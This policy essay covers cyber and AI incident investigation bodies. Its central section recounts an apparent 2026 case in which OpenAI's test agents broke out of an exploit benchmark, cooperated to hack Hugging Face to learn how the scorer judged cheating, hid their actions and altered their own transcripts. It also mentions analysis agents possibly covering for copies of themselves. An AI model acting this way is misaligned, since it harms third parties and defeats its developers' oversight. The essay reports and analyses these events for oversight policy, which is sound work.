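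Knake and colleagues expected the board to start with SolarWinds, but it never reviewed that incident. They had advised it to focus on the failures of federal agencies, which the president could order to cooperate, and to earn credibility by criticising the government first.

### From Log4j to Microsoft

The board's first report, in 2022, dealt with a flaw in Log4j, free software that programmers had built into products around the world. The board gave general advice to almost anyone who writes or runs software, recommending better reporting, closer monitoring of threats and a change in the industry's attitude to security.

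The second report, in 2023, covered Lapsus$, a hacking group that used simple methods to extort well-known companies. The board urged organisations to adopt sign-in methods that stay secure even when an employee falls for a fake message, and phone companies to tighten their security. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, later cited the report in an advisory on SIM swapping, in which a criminal gets a phone company to transfer a victim's number to the criminal's phone.

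Witnesses criticised both reports at a January 2024 hearing, the record of which was published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Tarah Wheeler, a co-author of the workshop report who runs a security company, said the advice amounted to installing updates and using better sign-in checks, which everyone already knew. She suggested that such a board, investigating a plane crash, might have concluded that the pilot flew into the ground and should avoid doing so again. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 large technology companies, said the Lapsus$ report seemed to repeat what others had recommended. Greene now agrees that the board should not have investigated Lapsus$, because it had no special access to the facts and was never meant to be a government think tank.

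The third report, in 2024, was much more specific. Chinese hackers had broken into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and stolen tens of thousands of emails from senior American officials. The board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). It also found that Microsoft had not noticed the theft of its "cryptographic crown jewels" until a customer raised the alarm (quoted in Rosenzweig, 2026, *Quo iisti CSRB?*). The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul.

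The board had therefore used a finished investigation of one intrusion to advise a named company on how to develop its future products, but it did not review any of those products before release. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded with a memo telling all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Greene credits the board for this, but he worked on the review, so he is hardly neutral. Microsoft also had government customers who were angry about their stolen email, and a memo is weaker evidence than safer software would be. Still, the company cooperated without a subpoena and changed its instructions to staff in response to harsh criticism.

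General advice is usually safer for an investigator to give, but in the first two reports it was of limited use because readers could have found much the same advice elsewhere. The Microsoft report had more effect, probably because the board had interviewed the people involved and found errors that the company had not disclosed.

### Members with other employers

Wheeler said that if the NTSB worked like the CSRB, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and an executive from Delta Air Lines would conduct its investigations. In the Microsoft review, a Google employee on the board would have had an interest in harsh findings, because Google competes with Microsoft in email and cloud services. An employee of one of Microsoft's business partners might have had an interest in lenient ones.

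The government had rules on conflicts of interest. Industry members served in a personal capacity, disclosed their finances and took annual ethics training. Before the Microsoft review, DHS excluded four members and cleared twelve to take part, according to a second set of published answers from CISA (2024). Career ethics lawyers at the department approved these decisions.

Excluding members with conflicts of interest often removes the people who know the technology best. The board's charter, published by CISA (2023), let the agency's director invite other people to join a particular review. But Greene writes that the board could not easily add voting members, and he wants it to have temporary ones. Herr told the senators that a board with no possible conflicts would be too disconnected from the industry to be useful. He preferred a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who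 had to step aside. Miller's member companies were divided over whether industry should have seats at all.

The board's membership also made it harder to give it more power. DHS had asked Congress to let the board issue subpoenas. Wheeler thought that an independent board should have subpoena power but that the existing one "absolutely should not", because industry members could appear to be using subpoenas against competitors, and officials could appear to be using them to regulate indirectly. Miller added that subpoenas would damage CISA's cooperative relationship with companies. The government still kept the same kind of membership. When employees of Verizon and Palo Alto Networks left in 2024, the new members included people from the security companies SentinelOne and Red Canary, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *DHS, CISA Name New Cyber Safety Review Board Members*.

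### The Salt Typhoon inquiry

In late 2024 the board began to review Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies, while CISA was helping organisations respond to the attacks. Greene, then a senior CISA official, says that companies, including victims, worried that anything they told CISA would go straight to the board. He spent much of his time until January 20, 2025 assuring them that it would not. Companies were more comfortable sharing embarrassing information with the FBI and the National Security Agency, although both also had seats on the board. Greene calls the failure to make the board visibly independent of CISA and other agencies "perhaps the biggest mistake" in its design.

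This is direct evidence that an investigator's other connections can make companies less candid, and it comes from someone admitting a fault in his own work. However, he does not name a company that withheld anything, and the companies were worried about confidential help during an attack, not about the board's recommendations. But an agency that tested a company's product before release and investigated it afterwards could cause the same worry. Britain's planned firewall for driverless cars would not remove that worry, because inspectors there will be able to use data that the regulator already holds.

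Greene also thinks the board should wait until an incident is over, because an earlier review would take time from the people still trying to expel the attackers. The NTSB rarely has this problem because a crash has a clear end.

The inquiry might also have tested whether the board could review its own advice. The board had told phone companies in 2023 to improve their security, and a year later it had to find out how hackers had got into their networks. To report honestly, it might have had to say whether its earlier advice would have helped, but it never reached that point.

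### Dismissal

In January 2025, days into President Trump's second term, DHS dismissed every member of the board. In a memo, the acting secretary gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The department dismissed the members of all its other advisory boards at the same time, including one on AI safety and security, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). An aviation security committee dating from the 1988 Pan Am bombing also lost its members, Corporate Compliance Insights reported. Trump left Biden's order in force, so the board still formally existed, but its Salt Typhoon review stopped.

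The board's advice probably did not cause the dismissal of its members, since the department also dismissed committees that had never criticised Microsoft or a similar company. The administration attacked the CSB's studies directly but could not close that board without Congress. Nobody made a comparable public case against the CSRB's recommendations, yet the department removed all the CSRB's members with one memo.

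The board's weak legal footing therefore caused most of the damage. A statute could have given the board permanent staff, its own budget and a duty to finish its reviews. It would not have fully protected the members, as the dismissals at the NTSB show, and a president can also leave seats empty. The Biden administration had asked Congress to make the board permanent, but Congress had not done so by the time Trump took office.

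The board's membership caused problems mainly afterwards, by giving people a reason not to restore the board as it was. In 2025 Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked DHS to review the board's structure before appointing anyone. He said there was "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest". He overlooked the four members who recused themselves from the Microsoft review, but he was right that the department was overseeing its own board.

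### Attempts to replace it

Troy Edgar, the department's incoming deputy secretary, told senators in February 2025 that the department would reconstitute the board "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. In May, four Democratic senators asked for the board to be reconstituted immediately. They wrote in a letter quoted by MeriTalk that the dismissals had "undermined cyber defense preparations" across the country. By late November 2026, the department had not announced any new members.

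That month, Microsoft's email service, the FAA's air traffic network, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency all had serious failures within six days. Officials did not blame hackers for any of them. Rosenzweig wished the board could have reviewed the Microsoft outage, which the company attributed to a defect introduced in July, equipment that was already offline and a surge in traffic. The board had never examined an accidental outage, so it might not have taken the case. If it had, it would have been investigating a company that it had told two years earlier to change its culture.

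Two bills would replace the board with one that also covers AI. Senator Ed Markey's bill, from September 2026, would create a board of five Senate-confirmed members with subpoena power and a remit that includes near misses, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The members would work separately from regulators and would not assign legal fault. In November, Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House. It would put the new board inside CISA, whose connection to the old board had worried companies during Salt Typhoon. Both bills were still in committee in late November and will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

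## The OpenAI–Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no members at the time, and no American public body was specifically responsible for investigating such a failure without assigning blame. OpenAI invited METR, an evaluator, to take part in the investigation. METR already tested leading AI models, including OpenAI's, so it had the kind of prior involvement that an AI incident agency would have if it advised on models before release.

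### The attack

OpenAI was running a set of tests called ExploitGym, in which AI agents have to exploit known weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately in a closed environment. Instead, hundreds of them cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face that peaked between July 11 and July 13.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly a day later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

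### From evaluator to investigator

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that tests how well AI systems carry out substantial tasks on their own, including dangerous ones such as cyberattacks. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

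In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, on the danger that AI agents inside the leading companies might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and a lot of confidential information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' wishes, in some cases by escaping from test environments.

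On July 28, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate serious incidents of this kind. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. METR was recommending such investigations and was well placed to carry them out, so it had an interest in showing that they could work, but it had no obvious interest in any particular explanation of the attack.

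### The agreement with OpenAI

Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the inquiry with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. They set out the terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

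OpenAI defined the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. In practice nearly all the evidence dated from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

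The first six questions closely resembled ones in METR's own proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. It was a fair question, though the answer could shift attention from the models to the test. METR found that the test had contributed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR concluded that agents given impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat.

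The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. An accident investigator would normally consider all of these. Under terms like METR's, the NTSB could have described what Uber's software did in the Tempe crash but not how the company had managed its testing.

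OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, and METR had to negotiate how it described the redactions. In an air accident inquiry, the manufacturer can comment on the draft, but the investigator decides what to publish.

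### What the inquiry found

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, and some took steps to hide what they were doing.

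The inquiry also corrected the first explanation of the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had already worked out the answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to disqualify answers they had obtained by cheating. This finding is useful for preventing another attack, since guarding the answers more closely would not alone have removed the motive. It is also some evidence that METR had not prejudged the case, because it contradicted the account that was current when METR started.

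In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. As Forlini pointed out, the company did not publish the prompt it had given the agents. But METR reported that OpenAI had told each agent to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Outsiders therefore learned from METR that the agents had not simply misunderstood a vague request.

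### Evidence from one company

The investigators could not collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for datasets, and OpenAI decided what to provide. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In its early drafts, METR noted the gaps in this data. OpenAI then supplied a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

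To check how complete their dataset was, the investigators tried to trace each of 100 randomly sampled messages to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant message traffic, although most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity. This check is a better safeguard than a company's assurance, and it shows that an investigator without legal powers can still test some of what it receives. The investigators relied on OpenAI's word for other points, including its statement that it had not redacted the transcripts.

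Some agents had altered parts of their own records, a further weakness in the evidence that wreckage does not have. METR detected small, obvious changes in about 7 percent of the transcripts, but it could not rule out that it had missed others.

### Using AI to investigate AI

Many transcripts were so long that three people could not have read them in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, then checked as many of the results as they could. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

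The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summarised a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR warned that its anecdotes might therefore be too charitable to the attackers, or might exaggerate how well they had coordinated. Copies of the model the analysis agents ran on had also taken part in the attack, so the analysis agents might have been somewhat inclined to cover for them. The investigators found no example of this, but were not confident that they would have detected it. Perrigo (2026) pointed out the same problem in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*.

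Using another developer's model would have reduced the conflict, but OpenAI might have been unwilling to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. It could have avoided this problem by getting a second opinion from an openly available model run on its own premises, though that model might have made more mistakes.

METR used about $400,000 of computing in six days, which is almost 3 percent of the Chemical Safety Board's annual budget. A public agency without a computing budget would have to ask the company under investigation for computing, as METR did.

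### What METR gained from its earlier work

METR's experience as an evaluator helped it investigate. It had already thought about how to study misbehaving agents, so it had questions ready when it got access to these. It knew from its May report that AI agents often make poor analysts, so it was alert to that weakness in its own method. Its staff had also handled confidential material from several AI companies, which probably made it easier for OpenAI to give it access.

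The inquiry was fast as a result. METR reached an agreement eight days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and published its report four weeks later. ICAO wants preliminary reports on air accidents about as quickly, and like them, METR's report concentrates on facts. After a preliminary report, air accident investigators go on to analyse the causes, but METR had no agreement to continue its inquiry.

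METR also needed only three people for six days partly because it attempted less, leaving others to investigate the breach itself. Knake and colleagues expected a cyber board to need months for its forensic work.

### What METR had to lose

The clearest evidence that METR's position affected its work comes from METR itself. In a footnote, METR wrote that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies" and that it did not want to discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These considerations affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but the investigators said they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

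Investigators rarely admit this, and the admission makes the rest of the report more believable, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher. Besides asking for redactions, OpenAI commented on the report, and METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. The NTSB also takes comments from Boeing, but it can investigate Boeing crashes without the company's permission.

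METR depends on AI companies because both of its roles require access that the companies give voluntarily. A firm that OpenAI hired for a single investigation might also have softened its wording in the hope of more work, but METR had more at stake because it tests models from the same few companies year after year. A public agency with a legal right to evidence would have much less reason to worry about being invited back. But if it also offered voluntary reviews before release, those reviews would still depend on companies wanting to take part.

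In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes a broader case against METR's independence while discussing a plan to place its evaluators inside Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from such work under the independence rules for company auditors. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that a company can revoke its access at any time. These two objections apply equally to the OpenAI inquiry.

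### Was METR reviewing its own work?

METR's investigation was self-review in the strict sense only if METR had evaluated one of the two models before the attack, and it is unclear whether it had. OpenAI gave METR its most capable internal models for the May report, but nobody has said publicly whether they included the research model behind most of the attack. METR could not test that model during the inquiry because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it. The case therefore can't show how an evaluator behaves when a model it has passed later fails.

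A weaker form of self-review did arise. METR's May report assessed the risk from agents inside OpenAI, and OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been communicating without permission during training since that month. An outsider could reasonably ask whether METR should have found this behaviour, or whether OpenAI had shown METR the relevant material. The August inquiry addressed neither question because its terms excluded the earlier training incidents and any search for a broader pattern.

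Because of those exclusions, METR did not have to judge its own May report, but it does not appear to have sought them for that reason. In July it had proposed that investigators ask whether an incident was part of a broader pattern. The May report had also warned about agents escaping from test environments, so a wider inquiry might well have vindicated the report. In that respect, METR's position resembled the NTSB's with Waymo.

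### Objections to the scope

The sharpest criticism was that OpenAI controlled the inquiry. In a September 9 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He also asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested. The official period was longer than a week, but the evidence METR used came mostly from a single week.

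Blumenthal also described what the narrow scope might have missed. After METR published its report, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks. This did not contradict METR's findings, because METR had stated that its inquiry did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. But a reader who saw only the headline figures could easily have thought that the problem was limited to one week in July.

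Republican senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation and wrote that Americans "deserve to know the details of what went on" (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). Common Dreams reported that two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal agency to investigate AI companies.

METR defended the inquiry as "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. OpenAI had no legal duty to admit investigators, yet it shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, let them question nine of its researchers, and extended the inquiry when they said their data was incomplete. METR thought it especially valuable that outsiders had started investigating while the company was still working out what had happened.

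The defence shows convincingly that this investigation was better than no outside inquiry. It makes a weaker case for using the investigation as a model, because companies also learn from a precedent what they can refuse. OpenAI chose the period, kept its safeguards out of scope and could edit the result, and it still received public thanks for its openness. Another company might reasonably expect the same treatment in return for the same access.

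Legal proceedings could make companies less forthcoming in future investigations. On September 29 a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the attack, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR's conclusions lack the statutory protection that the Chemical Safety Board's have. OpenAI's control over redactions gave it some of the reassurance such a law would provide, but also let it decide what to withhold.

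### The inquiry METR wanted

METR's July 28 proposal went much further than the August investigation. Under it, companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would try to trace the behaviour to particular parts of a model's training, then judge whether the company's remedies would deal with the cause.

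| What METR proposed | What it had in August |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| See complete transcripts, or reconstruct the incident in its original environment | It had about 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | It spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | The origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
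| Assess whether the remedies address the cause | The remedies were out of scope |

For an even more thorough inquiry, METR suggested removing parts of the training data and retraining the model to see whether the behaviour changed. This would be the closest AI equivalent to bench-testing a failed component, but it could be very expensive for a large model. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but accepts that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner.

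One lead from August shows why the wider inquiry would help. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted instructions from one another. METR could not pursue this because training was out of scope. OpenAI could have investigated it internally, but outsiders would have had to rely on the company's account of its training methods.

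In September METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said Altman had declined to appear. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers the attack, similar behaviour across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. Within five months, METR had gone from evaluating to investigating to giving legislators general advice. It based that advice partly on an inquiry whose scope OpenAI had limited and partly on incidents it had collected from other companies.

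### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in October raised doubts about whether employees could safely speak to outside investigators. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, says the company dismissed them after an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust.

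The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said separately that the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, without giving further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

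Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company is entitled to protect trade secrets even from an evaluator it invited, and a well-meaning employee who shared too much could have broken a legitimate rule. It is also unclear whether Korbak's contact with METR concerned the Hugging Face inquiry or other work.

In August, METR had found the staff it interviewed forthcoming. The dismissals, justified or not, may make other employees less willing to talk. In their letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three wrote that the company's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They had an obvious grievance, but an engineer who heard that a colleague lost his job over contact with METR would have good reason to check with a lawyer before answering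 METR's next question.

As at Hanford, the threat to witnesses' candour came from their employer. Nobody suggested that employees distrusted METR because it also evaluated models. The dual role could still confuse them, since a company may allow its staff to discuss one subject with METR as an evaluator and forbid them to discuss another. Protection for witnesses in an official investigation would help only if they could tell when they were speaking to an investigator rather than an evaluator.

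### Back inside OpenAI

METR kept working with OpenAI after the attack. In October it reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, who will use some of the same internal resources as the company's own researchers.

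Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September promise to give outsiders the same access as employees. Some of the published terms improve on those of August. Apollo Research, another of the assessors, says that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which warns readers that evidence is missing but leaves the employee's account unpublished.

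METR's new task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR will be able to test versions of the model saved during training and set its own priorities within the agreed access. This is closer to giving advance advice on a specific system than anything in the August inquiry. If a model from that run later caused a serious incident and OpenAI called METR in again, METR would have to examine why its own assessment had not prevented the incident.

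## Proposals for an AI incident agency

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation and within limits OpenAI set. Several proposals would give such investigations to a public body with legal powers. They explain how the body would investigate, but few discuss whether it should also advise on models before release.

### What the proposals would have an agency do

One of the simplest proposals is *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies would have to report certain incidents, and anyone else could report them voluntarily. After a significant incident, an independent board would look for the root cause and make safety recommendations. CSET expects the findings to help developers improve their designs and legislators write better rules. The board's advice would be general and based on completed investigations,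 and CSET does not propose any review of models before release.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI concluded that existing reporting laws are weak and that governments also need powers to investigate. The laws of California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same way, with four categories. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer, but only outside a test designed to provoke deception and only if the event shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face attack met all these conditions. California officials later said it did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Even when an incident must be reported, the laws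 require little more than a date and a short summary.

In September 2026, Arnold and Llerena called for a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB, with authority to compel documents and testimony. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their view that investigations should "open only upon clear triggers and be bound to the incident". One agency would have priority, so companies would not face several inquiries at once. In the quoted passages, they do not discuss advice before deployment. Read strictly, their limits on investigations would rule out reviewing a model before release, and perhaps also a hazard study like those of the Chemical Safety Board.

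They also want the agency to work with outside experts such as METR. Those experts might have tested the model for its developer, so they could end up reviewing their own work even if the agency had never reviewed the model. A rule on conflicts of interest would have to cover contractors as well as staff.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published its brief the same month. The brief recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those that happen during training, testing or a company's internal use. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include events that could have caused harm. GovAI also wants rules specifying the data that developers must preserve, and a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports.

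All seven of GovAI's recommendations concern incidents rather than reviews of new models. But one would require developers to plan how to fix a failure, with checks that they carry out the plan. Somebody would have to decide whether the plan was good enough, and if the investigator could reject it, the investigator would become a regulator.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would give an agency much more power. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. Suppose a developer had claimed that its model could not meaningfully help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and then discovered someone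 using it for coaching in an attack on an electricity substation. The developer would have to tell the agency within 24 hours.

The agency could coordinate the emergency response, investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to change their procedures. Ortega supports this combination partly by citing aviation, where the NTSB investigates and the FAA changes the rules, but Congress deliberately separated those two agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, is a closer precedent because it both investigates incidents and changes its own rules.

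Ortega also considers advance advice, though only in a footnote. Developers could avoid reporting incidents by making as few claims as possible, so the same agency might review each case before release. It would check that the case was properly structured and included broad claims, such as the absence of unacceptable cyber risk. Every later incident would then be evidence against a document the agency had already accepted. The agency could answer that it had checked only the structure, but that would probably do little to reassure victims of an attack.

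OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also named both the FAA and the NTSB as models at a conference on September 15, 2026, where he said that some accidents were unavoidable with new technology, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). Only the FAA can certify or ground aircraft, so an agency like the NTSB would constrain OpenAI much less than one like the FAA. In the reported remarks, Altman talked about learning from each accident and did not say whether AI models should need anything like a certificate.

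### Investigators and reporting rules in Congress

Several bills introduced in 2026 would require companies to report AI incidents, but only two of those below would clearly create an investigator.

| Bill | Would it create an investigator? | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (House, June) | The sponsor's summary describes none | Developers report dangerous capabilities and incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days |
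| Secure AI Development Act (Senate, July) | Its new board would develop tests and best practices | The National Security Agency gets access to models before release |
| FRONTIER Act (House, July) | No | Developers report incidents within 72 hours and undergo audits; Commerce can suspend a model |
| Senator Markey's bill (Senate, September) | Yes, a separate board | The board can subpoena witnesses and review near misses |
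| ROOT CAUSE Act (House, November) | Yes, inside CISA | The board would review cyber and AI incidents |

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the first of these proposals on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Developers could file a brief initial report and add to it later. The bill would not clearly require anyone to investigate why an incident happened.

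The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. It counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is harmed, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. But the Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) points out that the department receiving the reports could not issue subpoenas or demand documents. The institute is preparing comments for the bill's sponsors.

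The FRONTIER Act would leave continuous review to private organisations. Each of the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to retain a licensed verification organisation to assess it. In some circumstances that organisation would have to refer a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could suspend a model provisionally for up to 45 days, or for up to 90 days by final order. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. An investigator that Congress added later could examine the auditors' work without having taken part in it.

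Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on July 21 without co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), at least 21 days before release. A developer that refused could face fines of at least $100,000 a day. After getting access, the NSA would share security guidance specific to the model, but the developer could ignore it and the NSA would have no formal veto over the release.

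Warner's bill would also set up an AI Risk Board, with members from several agencies and outside experts, some of them affiliated with AI developers. Members would have to disclose their financial and employment ties and stay out of decisions that would directly benefit them or their employers. These rules deal with money rather than earlier advice, so they would not necessarily stop a member who had designed a test from later helping the board examine why it had missed a danger.

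Senator Ed Markey's bill comes closest to Arnold and Llerena's proposal. Johnson reports that it would create a five-member board with no more than three members from one party, and that the staff would include engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. The board would mainly review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face might not qualify for such a review because the company is private, but the board could also study weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. These studies would let it give general advice, but Johnson describes no role for it in reviewing models before release.

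The ROOT CAUSE Act followed in November. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on it alongside proposals for safeguards on the government's own AI agents.

Other legislators have focused on stopping dangerous models rather than investigating them. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). PYMNTS reported that an older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would put a testing programme in the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying advanced systems until they met its criteria. That programme would be a regulator, although it would also collect data on the likelihood of incidents.

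Senators from both parties tried to agree on a broader law in September. They considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of campaign groups urged senators to require independent audits and keep state laws. The coalition asked for more examination of models before deployment but not for an accident investigator.

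Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. In November, Senate Democrats were debating how to legislate quickly in the next Congress, and one senator proposed a select committee on AI (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Any of these bills that has not passed before the next Congress begins will have to start again.

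### Who reviews models before release now

A new agency would join several public bodies that already examine AI models. In the United States, the main civilian one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In 2024, under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release.

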